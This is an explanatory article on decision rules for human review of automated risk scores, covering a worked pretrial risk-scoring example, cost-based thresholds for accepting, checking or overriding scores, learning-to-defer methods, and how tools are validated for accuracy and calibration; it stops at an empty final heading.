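# Human-in-the-loop decision rules for automated risk assessment tools

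## What do automated risk tools produce, and what can people do with the result?

An automated risk tool is software or a scoring formula that uses facts about a case to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. Judges use these tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, child protection agencies when deciding which reports to investigate, hospitals when deciding whom to admit to intensive care, and lenders when deciding who gets a loan. Usually a person sees the estimate and then makes the decision, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. A decision rule is a written instruction on which estimates this person should act on directly, which cases they should look into first, and when they may decide the other way.

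The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US judges see at bail hearings, is a convenient example because its whole formula is public. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, the foundation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records, about half of them usable. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of jurisdictions now give the PSA to judges.

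### One arrest, from record to decision

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court hearing from last year. No court has ever sent him to jail. Staff take these facts from official records. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use anything he says in an interview or anything from his juvenile record.

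Nine factors determine three scores: one each for failure to appear in court, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent offence. With the points from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the man's case scores as follows (a dash means the factor does not count towards that score).

| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
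| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent (extra point if 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
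| Missed hearings, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | None | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Fixed tables convert the totals to scores. The violence flag requires four points, and he has two, so he is not flagged. In a real court, software does the calculation because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits doing it by hand. It also prohibits combining the three scores into one.

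A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the one that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during a trial of the PSA. If both six-point scores were below 5, the recommendation was a signature bond, which means release with no money down. If either reached 5, the recommendation was cash bail. The violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges also led to cash bail, whatever the other scores. (The formula has since changed.)

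The man's score of 5 for new arrest therefore leads to a recommendation of cash bail. If he had turned 23 before the arrest, he would have two fewer points, his score would be 4, and the recommendation would be a signature bond.

The judge gets a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge may also know things the formula leaves out. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lists the severity of the charges, what the prosecutor, the defence and any victims report, and the defendant's work, schooling, family and housing. Relevant facts available to the decision-maker but not to the tool are called private information, and much of the case for keeping a person in the loop depends on them.

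### Which parts are predictions

The example contains an outcome, a score, a threshold and a recommendation. Only the score is a prediction. People chose the other three.

The PSA's developers first chose which outcomes to predict. The PSA predicts arrests, which depend on police activity and on what the defendant does. Under the definition in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a missed hearing counts only if the court responds, for example with a warrant. Definitions also vary by place. APPR counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest, but in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, a study in Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) counted only arrests that led to a jail booking.

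The score puts a defendant in a group of people with similar records. Among the Multnomah County defendants whom Lovins and Magnuson studied, 14.5% of those with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court, compared with 43.2% of those with the highest, so most people with the highest score did not miss court. These rates may not hold elsewhere, and APPR warns that a court new to the PSA will not know what its scores of 1 and 6 mean until it has collected data.

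The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call where to set it a normative matter. No data can establish whether a 20% or a 45% chance of rearrest should count as high risk, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

The recommendation is also a matter of local policy. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges and the PSA, describes a grid coloured from green (least restrictive) to red (most restrictive), on which the court, public defenders and prosecutors together choose the entry for each pair of scores. Their choices vary widely between counties. In Multnomah County the scores do not affect whether the judge releases someone, only how closely the county monitors them afterwards, from no contact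 to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit. The man with a 4 and a 5 would be assigned a monitoring level there, but would face a recommendation of cash bail under Dane County's old formula. APPR's guide leaves detention off the grid because eligibility for detention is a question of law, and calls the entries "presumptive" conditions so that judges do not read them as recommendations.

Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes and contains no information about whether intervening would help. Some defendants would attend court, and others would miss it, whether or not bail was set. APPR's guide reports that no sound study has found that money bail improves attendance, while court date reminders improve it by roughly 30 to 50 percent. This evidence suggests that a high failure-to-appear score is a better reason to send a reminder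 than to set money bail.

### Kinds of tool

The PSA is a points-based formula. Its designers appear to have fitted a standard statistical model to past cases and rounded the results to whole numbers so that anyone can follow the arithmetic. A machine-learned model relies more on software, which searches past cases for the combinations of facts that best predict the outcome. One common type, the random forest, averages the results of many decision trees. A language model takes text as input, such as a police affidavit or a caseworker's notes, and can produce a rating based on it.

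Most criminal justice tools in use are still points-based or use similar statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learned exception, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board, though their search was not exhaustive. Even COMPAS, the commercial product at the centre of much public argument about algorithms in court, seems to be roughly linear, as far as outsiders can reconstruct it. Part of the explanation may be that more elaborate methods can gain little from the handful of inputs, such as age, record and pending charges. Studies that compare the methods on such data give mixed results.

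Language models could also use case notes, which hold details that no nine-factor form records. In one early test, however, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model deciding in the judge's place classified defendants less accurately than the judge.

### Accept, check, override

A person who receives a recommendation can accept, check or override it. Accepting it means acting on it without further inquiry. Checking it means gathering or reviewing more information before deciding whether to follow it. Overriding it means deciding against it. An override is upward if the person treats the case as riskier than the recommendation implies, and downward if they treat it as less risky.

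A judge accepts the tool's result by setting cash bail for the man above based on the printout. If the judge learns that he missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital, and releases him on a signature bond instead, the judge overrides the result downward.

It is easy to overlook checking the records, and the scoring manual covers a case where doing so helps. Suppose the man's pending charge is in another state and the record does not show whether the case is still open. Staff must then leave the charge out of the score, though they may tell the court about it and contact the court in the other state. Without the charge, his new-arrest total falls from seven points to four, his score falls from 5 to 3, and the recommendation becomes a signature bond. Staff can't tell from the score alone whether that recommendation rests on a gap in the records, but a phone call would establish this.

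Overrides can run mostly in one direction, and the direction varies. Imai and colleagues report that in a trial in four Utah counties, judges who saw the PSA overrode upward in 46.1% of cases, setting cash bail when the recommendation was release, and downward in 5.6%. In Dane County, the judge overrode upward in 7.4% of cases and downward in 17.1%, according to figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Both places used the same instrument, but each had its own formula for turning scores into recommendations, and the Utah judges worked from paper files with no hearing. An override rate therefore depends as much on how strict the local formula is as on how strict the judges are.

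### Errors and accuracy in 1,000 invented cases

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, a tool puts each of them in one of three bands, and the court later records who missed a hearing.

| Band | Predicted chance | People | Missed court | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Medium | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| High | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 190 | 810 |

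The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 19%. If the court flags everyone in the high band, it flags 80 people who go on to miss court and 120 who do not, who are false positives. The 110 people in the lower bands who miss court are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to include the medium band cuts the false negatives to 50 and raises the false positives to 360.

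Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The court classifies 770 of the 1,000 people correctly if it flags only the high band, and 810 if it flags nobody.

The term "false positive rate" is sometimes used for two different percentages. The 120 false positives are 15% of the people who attended court but 60% of the people flagged. The gap widens when the outcome is rare. Suppose only 50 people in 1,000 would have the outcome, and the tool still flagged 42% of them and 15% of everyone else. About 87% of the flags would then be wrong. The PSA's violence flag has this problem. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found that 10.1% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of the rest, so about nine in ten flags were false positives. The county does not show the flag to judges.

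Two further measures do not depend on a threshold. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the 190 who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 810 who attended, with a tie counted as half. There are 190 × 810 = 153,900 possible pairs. The person who missed court is in the higher band in 82,200 of them and in the same band in 46,500, so the AUC is (82,200 + 23,250) / 153,900, or 0.69. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The invented tool's AUC is similar to those of real pretrial tools, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 in one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

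The second measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. The table shows perfect calibration, since 10% of the people scored at 10% missed court, and the other bands match too. A tool can have either property without the other. Relabeling the bands 20%, 40% and 80% would leave the AUC at 0.69, because the order of the cases would not change, but every prediction would be double the true rate. Scoring all 1,000 people at 19% would keep calibration perfect but lower the AUC to 0.5. An agency that only needs to rank a queue can use a poorly calibrated tool, but a person deciding whether a 40% risk justifies bail needs that figure to be accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

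Real courts never have the full table, because someone who stays in jail cannot miss a hearing or commit a new offence outside.

### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to conflate in public debate: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

Measuring how well a tool predicts doesn't show whether it predicts better than judges. In the invented figures, the tool has an AUC of 0.69, and its 200 flags include 80 of the 190 people who miss court. If judges picked the 200 riskiest people without the tool and identified 95 of those who miss court, they would do better than the tool, perhaps because they heard something in court that no record contains. If they identified only 60, the tool would do better, even though its own performance is the same in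 both cases.

The third question also remains open. Judges who catch 60 unaided might ignore the scores and still catch 60, or follow them in the wrong cases and catch fewer. Judges who catch 95 might reach 105 with a tool that does worse than they do, provided it identifies people they would have missed. Whether a tool improves a judge's decisions depends on whether the two make different mistakes and whether the judge can tell which of them is wrong in a given case. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, the PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge and did not make the judge more accurate.

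The wording of official documents makes it easy to confuse one question with another. APPR describes use of the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements" as associated with better outcomes. That bears on the third question, but it cannot show how much the score contributed because the PSA was combined with other reforms. Lovins and Magnuson more carefully limit their validation to the tool's predictions and leave the effects of monitoring to separate analyses.

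Answering the third question also requires a standard for what counts as a better decision. A court could reduce missed hearings and new arrests just by detaining more people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the court gives to each unnecessary detention.

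## When is it worth accepting, checking or overriding a score?

Once an agency has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, it can derive a decision rule with simple arithmetic. Suppose a tool estimates, for each report a child protection agency receives, the probability *p* that the child will come to serious harm. The agency can investigate the report or close it. It assigns a loss of *a* to investigating a family whose child was safe, and a loss of *m* to closing the file on a child who then comes to serious harm. These losses need not be financial, but they have to be on the same scale. The derivation assumes that *p* is calibrated and that correct decisions carry no loss.

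### The threshold for acting

If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake only when the child was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it closes the report, the expected cost is *pm*. Investigating is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pm*, which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

Suppose the agency regards one missed child as ten times as bad as one needless investigation, so *a* = 1 and *m* = 10. The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The agency therefore investigates a family with a score of 10%, even though nine in ten children with that score are safe.

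Pauker and Kassirer published a threshold of this kind for medical treatment in 1975, assuming the treatment works. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, added the chance that it fails. The same correction applies to the agency. If an investigation protects only 40% of the children who need it, the benefit of acting falls from *pm* to 0.4*pm*, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. An agency with weak services therefore needs a higher probability before it investigates a family.

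### Adding a check

The agency can also have a caseworker phone the child's school and read the old files before anyone decides. We write *k* for the cost of this check and assume *k* = 0.3, where a needless investigation has a cost of 1.

If the check always reveals the truth, its only cost is *k*. Checking costs less than closing the report when *k* < *pm*, which means *p* is above *k*/*m* = 0.03. It costs less than investigating straight away when *k* < (1 − *p*)*a*, which means *p* is below 1 − *k*/*a* = 0.70. The agency should therefore check reports with *p* between 0.03 and 0.70 and accept the tool's result outside that range. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the corresponding pair of limits for medical tests, taking into account the test's reliability and risks.

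Caseworkers make mistakes too. Suppose this one recognises 80% of the children in danger and correctly clears 90% of the others, and the agency does whatever she concludes. The expected cost of a check is now

0.3 + (*p* × 0.2 × 10) + ((1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 1) = 0.4 + 1.9*p*.

Closing the report has an expected loss of 10*p*, so checking is better than closing when 0.4 < 8.1*p*, or *p* > 0.05. Investigating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so checking is better than investigating when 2.9*p* < 0.6, or *p* < 0.21. The upper limit has dropped from 0.70 to 0.21 because wrongly clearing a high-risk child is so harmful. Above about 0.31, checking would be useless even if it added no loss of its own, because an all-clear from this caseworker would still leave the probability above 0.09 and the agency would have to investigate anyway.

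The table applies these figures to 1,000 invented reports. The last three columns give the total expected cost of each rule.

| Score | Reports | Children in danger | No checks | Check everything | Check only 0.05 to 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 140 | 307 | 140 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 118 | 118 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 116 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 74 | 380 | 541 | 318 |

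Checking every report costs more than checking none. Doctors seem to make a similar mistake by overtesting some patients, and the opposite mistake by undertesting others. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used a model of heart attack risk to examine whom physicians test, and found that they tested patients with predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and left patients with predictably high risk untested.

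Staff time is usually short, so it is best used on reports near the threshold. A check saves about 0.34 on a report right at the threshold of 0.09, but only 0.02 on a report at 0.20. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also accounts for delay by modelling experts who have a queue, so each case sent to a person waits its turn. For the agency, a long queue raises *k* because every extra check holds up the others.

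The checking range depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threshold without checks | Check from | Check up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Missed child costs 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Missed child costs 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Check costs 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Caseworker recognises only 60% of children in danger | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
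| Caseworker clears only 80% of safe children | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

### Do the checker's errors depend on the score?

The calculation assumes the caseworker's error rates are the same at every score. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this assumption makes the checking range too narrow when a test gives graded results. A sensible caseworker would want strong evidence of danger before investigating a report scored at 3%, and strong reassurance before closing one scored at 30%. If she adjusts her standard like this, checking is worthwhile over a wider range than 0.05 to 0.21.

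Other evidence suggests that reviewers may perform worse than expected. A rule that selects cases by score changes the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for choosing which chest X-rays to send to a person. The rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods sent about a tenth of all cases to a person, those cases included 38% to 48% of the rare class.

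Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether an uneven mix of categories affects people's accuracy. Each of 226 online participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without being told whether they were right. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They did worse on whichever kind dominated their set, whereas people in earlier research on airport screening and mammography had tended to miss whatever was rare. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made participants doubt themselves and switch, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

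Laypeople sorting galaxies are very different from caseworkers, and it is unclear which pattern would hold in a child protection office. Most children in the caseworker's queue are safe. She would raise more false alarms if she behaved like the galaxy sorters, or miss more children in danger if she behaved like the airport screeners. Either change narrows the range, as the last two rows of the table show.

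Workload further complicates the decision. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. In its model, an expert's accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so the best case to send depends on how many the expert has already handled. The human performance in the model is simulated.

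### When a private fact justifies an override

Suppose the caseworker learns something the tool had no data on, such as that a violent former partner has moved back in. Whether she should override the score depends on the new fact's likelihood ratio, which is how often it turns up in cases where the child is in danger divided by how often it turns up in cases where the child is not.

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The threshold of 1/11 corresponds to odds of *a*/*m*, or 0.1, so an upward override pays when

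likelihood ratio > (*a*/*m*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 49, so overriding upward requires a fact about 4.9 times as likely in true cases as in others. At *p* = 0.5, the odds are even and the right-hand side is 0.1, so overriding downward requires a fact at least ten times as likely among safe children as in true cases.

A fact present in half of the dangerous cases and 5% of the rest has a ratio of 10, and would justify overriding the 2% score. A fact present in 30% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the rest has a ratio of 3. It raises the probability only to 5.8%, which is too low for an investigation but within the range where checking is worthwhile. If the caseworker has time to check, she needs a higher ratio than 4.9 to justify investigating immediately. With a score of 2%, she would need a ratio of nearly 13 to raise the probability above the range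 where checking is worthwhile.

The ratio has to come from cases with the same score. The Public Safety Assessment already adds points for a missed hearing, so a judge who overrides the score upward because the defendant missed a hearing last year counts it twice.

The standard example of a justified override comes from Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate to nearly zero. Lowering it from 90% to 5% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/170, which a broken leg could plausibly provide.

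Few facts that a caseworker knows and the tool doesn't are as informative as a broken leg is when predicting whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and its effect on the trip is obvious. A caseworker's feeling that a mother is being evasive may arise nearly as often in safe families as in unsafe ones. If so, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it should change the estimated risk almost not at all.

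Usually nobody knows the ratio. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say "This one is different", and ignoring them if they do worse than the table. He thought they would often do worse. Recht reports a later review of 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them and roughly level in 48%, while clinicians were substantially better in under 6%.

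Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable. In Meehl's comparison, the formula and the clinician have the same data and are judged by their average success. People with identical data must then get identical predictions, and the best prediction for each such group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it. A formula that estimates those rates well is very hard to beat on average. By this argument, a clinician has little reason to override a score after weighing the same facts differently. The argument doesn't apply to the broken-leg case, where the clinician has a fact that the formula lacks.

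### Sending cases to whoever decides them better

Computer scientists came to similar rules by asking when a model should pass a case on instead of predicting. This reject option goes back to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise the usual version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If an error carries a loss of 1 and passing a case on always carries a loss of *c*, the model should predict only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. With *c* = 0.1, it decides cases whose predicted risk is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 and passes on the rest. This is the same as the agency's rule for a perfect check when either mistake carries a loss of 1 and the check a loss of 0.1.

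A constant penalty for deferring a case to a person makes sense if that person is equally good at judging every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this penalty with the person's expected loss on each case and called the method learning to defer. They proved that the reject option, which uses a constant penalty, is the special case in which that loss is the same for every case.

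The paper's example is a model that detects skin cancer but performs badly on melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it passes every such case to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, more patients get a wrong diagnosis. The model should then keep those cases despite its low confidence, and pass on the ones the doctor diagnoses well. Similarly, if the doctor is more biased against a group of patients than the model is, the model should probably pass on fewer of that group's cases.

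When all errors count equally, Mozannar and Sontag's rule is to defer to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. A case should therefore stay with the model if the model has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 55% chance, but go to the person if those chances are 90% and 97%.

The child protection example leads to the same conclusion with unequal losses. A report at 0.5 is as uncertain as possible, yet the agency should investigate it without a check, because investigating has an expected loss of 0.5, while checking with a caseworker who misses one child in five has an expected loss of 1.35.

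Mozannar and Sontag show that building the most accurate tool possible and then comparing its confidence with the person's can fail. Suppose a simple model has to classify two groups of cases, and the person is already perfect on the larger group. A model fitted to all the cases may do badly on both groups, but one fitted only to the smaller group can do well there, and the person can decide the rest. The designer therefore needs to know the person's strengths before training the tool, which requires past cases with both the person's decision and the right answer.

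Choosing which cases to send to staff is harder when staff have information the tool never receives, because the tool has to predict from its own data when they will know something useful. Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers, so their results do not show how well real staff would do with the cases sent to them.

### Recommendations for people who do not always follow them

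Most tools covered here leave the decision in every case to a person, who may not follow the recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows that the most accurate recommendation may then be the wrong one to give. A recommendation has no effect when the person ignores it, so the designer should choose it for the cases in which the person will follow it.

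They tested the idea on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants and knew which job each applicant wanted. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. The tool had each applicant's personality type but no data on the job. Used perfectly, either piece of information alone would give the right decision 76% of the time.

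One version of the tool recommended hiring applicants of any type if at least half of that type were good. Another version left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway, and so recommended rejecting one more type. This advice was wrong for engineers of that type, but participants could recognise them and override it.

Participants without a tool made 69.5% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.2% for those using the version that predicted best on its own and 81.6% for those using the version that left out engineers. With two other versions, which sometimes gave no recommendation, participants made 78.8% and 80.1% of decisions correctly. Participants overrode the version that left out engineers in about a quarter of their decisions, and the version that predicted best on its own in a fifth. A high override rate therefore does not necessarily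 mean that a tool is failing.

The designers knew exactly what private information participants held and what it was worth, an advantage agencies rarely have. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations gave at least one answer that showed they misunderstood their tool, and the gains were clearer among the rest.

For agencies that only have records of decisions made without the tool, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training it to find cases where people tend to go wrong. This relies on people being more likely to follow its advice when they would otherwise have made a mistake. If managers later press staff to follow the tool more closely, this can do harm, because the advice was designed for people who override it.

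### Disputed costs, inaccurate scores and legal limits

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody writes it down or can say how bad a missed child or a needless night in jail is. A court that flags defendants with a 40% chance of missing a hearing, but not those with a 20% chance, is treating a missed hearing as between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a needless flag. Reasonable people will disagree about the right ratio. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a bail judge as balancing public safety and efficient court administration against various costs of incarceration, and people will weigh these differently.

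People can also disagree about the ratio and still agree on most cases. If some of the child protection agency's staff put it at 5 and others at 20, their thresholds are 0.17 and 0.05. Both groups would investigate reports that score above 0.17 and close those that score below 0.05. They disagree only about the reports in between, and the agency can publish how many there are.

Miscalibrated scores are a more serious practical problem, because the rule treats *p* as the true risk. If the tool's scores are double the true rates, the agency investigates families whose real risk is as low as 0.046, which raises the expected loss by up to 0.5 per case. If the scores are half the true rates, it closes reports with a real risk of up to 0.18, which raises the expected loss by up to 1.0. When misses are worse than needless action, scores that are too low do more damage than scores that are too high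 by the same factor.

Even a well-calibrated tool can go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades, even though they become ineffective within years. An agency that doesn't know when anyone last compared its scores with outcomes has little basis for a threshold as exact as 0.09.

The deepest objection is to using averages to decide about individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1942 called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to infer that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good answer to such arguments. If every patient is unique, doctors cannot learn from earlier patients either, and clinical experience is worth no more than statistics.

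Hill's answer defends prediction, but it does not settle what an authority may do to someone based on a prediction. Recht points out that, for the person affected, the individual impact matters more than the average impact. Violating a right also differs from causing a very large harm, because enough benefit to other people can outweigh any finite harm, while a right is supposed to hold regardless.

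To respect a right in this framework, the agency removes the options that would violate it before comparing costs. If the law forbids an intervention on the basis of a prediction, no value of *p* can justify it. If the law requires a person to examine every case before the agency intervenes, the agency can no longer investigate on the score alone. It must either close or check each report, and should check every report above 0.05, including those at 0.9. In the 1,000 invented reports, this requirement would raise the total cost from 318 to 374, because the caseworker would mistakenly clear some of the children in the 40% group.

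## How is a risk tool validated?

The rules in the previous section treat a score of 10% as a one-in-ten chance. Validation tests whether a tool's scores can be interpreted that way. An evaluator takes cases that the developers did not use to build the tool and usually compares the tool's scores with recorded outcomes, such as arrests or diagnoses. If the records hold no usable outcome, the evaluator compares the scores with the ratings of trained experts.

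### Accuracy against recorded outcomes

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviews 11 studies of six tools that US courts use before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite its AUC range of 0.64 to 0.73. Desmarais and colleagues judged this performance mostly "good to excellent", though in three comparisons the tools predicted notably less well for defendants of colour than for white defendants.

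In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies covering nearly 600,000 people. They relied mainly on 16 that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool. AUCs in those 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The tool with the most evidence, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in six studies. Fazel and colleagues called the evidence "poor to moderate".

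Two teams gave similar AUCs very different labels. Fazel and colleagues declined to use a standard cut-off for a good AUC because published cut-offs are inconsistent and what counts as good depends on what the tool is for.

The reviewers had good reason to set the other studies aside, because smaller studies and those by a tool's own developers typically reported higher AUCs. Including every study widens the AUC range for sentencing tools to 0.42 to 0.82. Of the 11 tools in the review, two had no eligible validation, and only the developers had validated another two.

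Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 better studies at high risk of bias, but conceded that their checklist came from medicine and may be too strict for crime data. One common fault is that researchers could search only one state's records, so someone who reoffended in another state counted as not having reoffended.

### Why a threshold needs calibration figures

A threshold rule needs calibrated scores, which a good AUC does not guarantee. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in only two of the 36 studies, both for the Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one study the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it predicted 1.3 times as many, with a margin of error that included perfect calibration.

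If every score were 1.9 times too high, the child protection agency from the previous section would start investigating at a true risk of 4.8%, about half its threshold. Once the agency knew about the error, it could divide every score by 1.9 to correct it.

The overall ratio of predicted to observed outcomes can hide errors within groups. Suppose a tool gives each of 800 men and 200 women a 20% risk of reoffending, and 180 of the men and 20 of the women reoffend. Overall, 200 of 1,000 people reoffend, as predicted. But the men's true rate is 22.5% and the women's is 10%, so a rule that acts above 15% would wrongly act on all 200 women. Fazel and colleagues cite work showing that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a US federal probation tool, was poorly calibrated for women and for the youngest and oldest people on probation. That tool had the highest pooled AUC in their review, at 0.73.

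The most useful validation result for a threshold rule is the observed outcome rate among cases scored just above and just below the threshold, measured separately for each large group the rule affects.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

A court sees whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those released reoffend, a rate of 15%. Based on these records, the rate if everyone had been released could be anywhere from 10.5% (105 in 1,000), if none of the 300 detained people would have reoffended, to 40.5% (405 in 1,000), if all of them would have.

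The problem is usually worst at high scores, because courts detain more of the defendants with those scores. The next table divides the same 1,000 defendants into three bands.

| Score | People | Released | Reoffended | Rate among released | Possible rate if all released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 45 | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 20% | 300 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 13% to 47% |
| 40% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10% to 85% |
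| All | 1,000 | 700 | 105 | 15% | 10.5% to 40.5% |

The tool looks perfectly calibrated among the people released, but the true rate in the top band, where the court most needs to know it, could be anything from 10% to 85%. If the judge released only the high scorers who had steady jobs and supportive families, the 40% rate observed among them is too low for the high scorers who were detained.

Selective labels also distort the AUC. If the rates of 10%, 20% and 40% hold for the detained people too, the tool's AUC is 0.69 for all 1,000 defendants but 0.64 for the 700 released. It is lower for the released group because the court has detained most of the high scorers, who are easiest to tell apart from everyone else. A tool can therefore look weaker in validation than it is, even when judges have no information beyond what the tool uses.

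### Narrowing the range

The simplest remedy is to report the bounds, as the last column of the table does. It is plausible that detained people are at least as risky as released people with the same score. If so, the lower limits rise to 10%, 20% and 40%, and the overall rate must be at least 19%. Its upper limit stays at 40.5%.

Another remedy is to compare strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose the court assigns cases to judges at random, and the figures above belong to a strict judge. A lenient colleague releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 171 reoffend. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike apart from chance, so the lenient judge's records apply to both. If all the defendants were released, the reoffending rate would be between 17.1% and 27.1%, a range of ten percentage points instead of thirty.

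The comparison also gives information about the defendants on whom the judges differ. The lenient judge released 200 more people than the strict judge, and 66 more of those she released reoffended. If she released everyone the strict judge would have released, the reoffending rate among the additional 200 was 33%. That condition may not hold if, for example, one judge worries about drug cases and the other about theft. The comparison also gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. Studies that compare algorithms with judges rely heavily on this method.

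Agencies outside the courts often do not assign cases to decision-makers at random. Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, notes that police forces do not assign officers to incidents at random, and suspects that the same is true in other settings. An officer with many repeat incidents may simply work in a more violent district.

The most direct remedy is to randomise release decisions. If the court released 30 of the 300 detained people at random and 12 reoffended, it could estimate that 40% of all 300 would reoffend if released, which would make the overall rate about 22.5%. With only 30 people, the margin of error would put the overall rate anywhere from roughly 17% to 28%, which is no better than the comparison of judges.

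Few courts would release people they consider dangerous just to validate a risk tool. Random decisions are easier to defend where they do little damage. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off and absorb the losses from defaults. A child protection agency can investigate a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise close, which takes staff time and intrudes on some families but leaves no child less protected.

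### When the record measures something else

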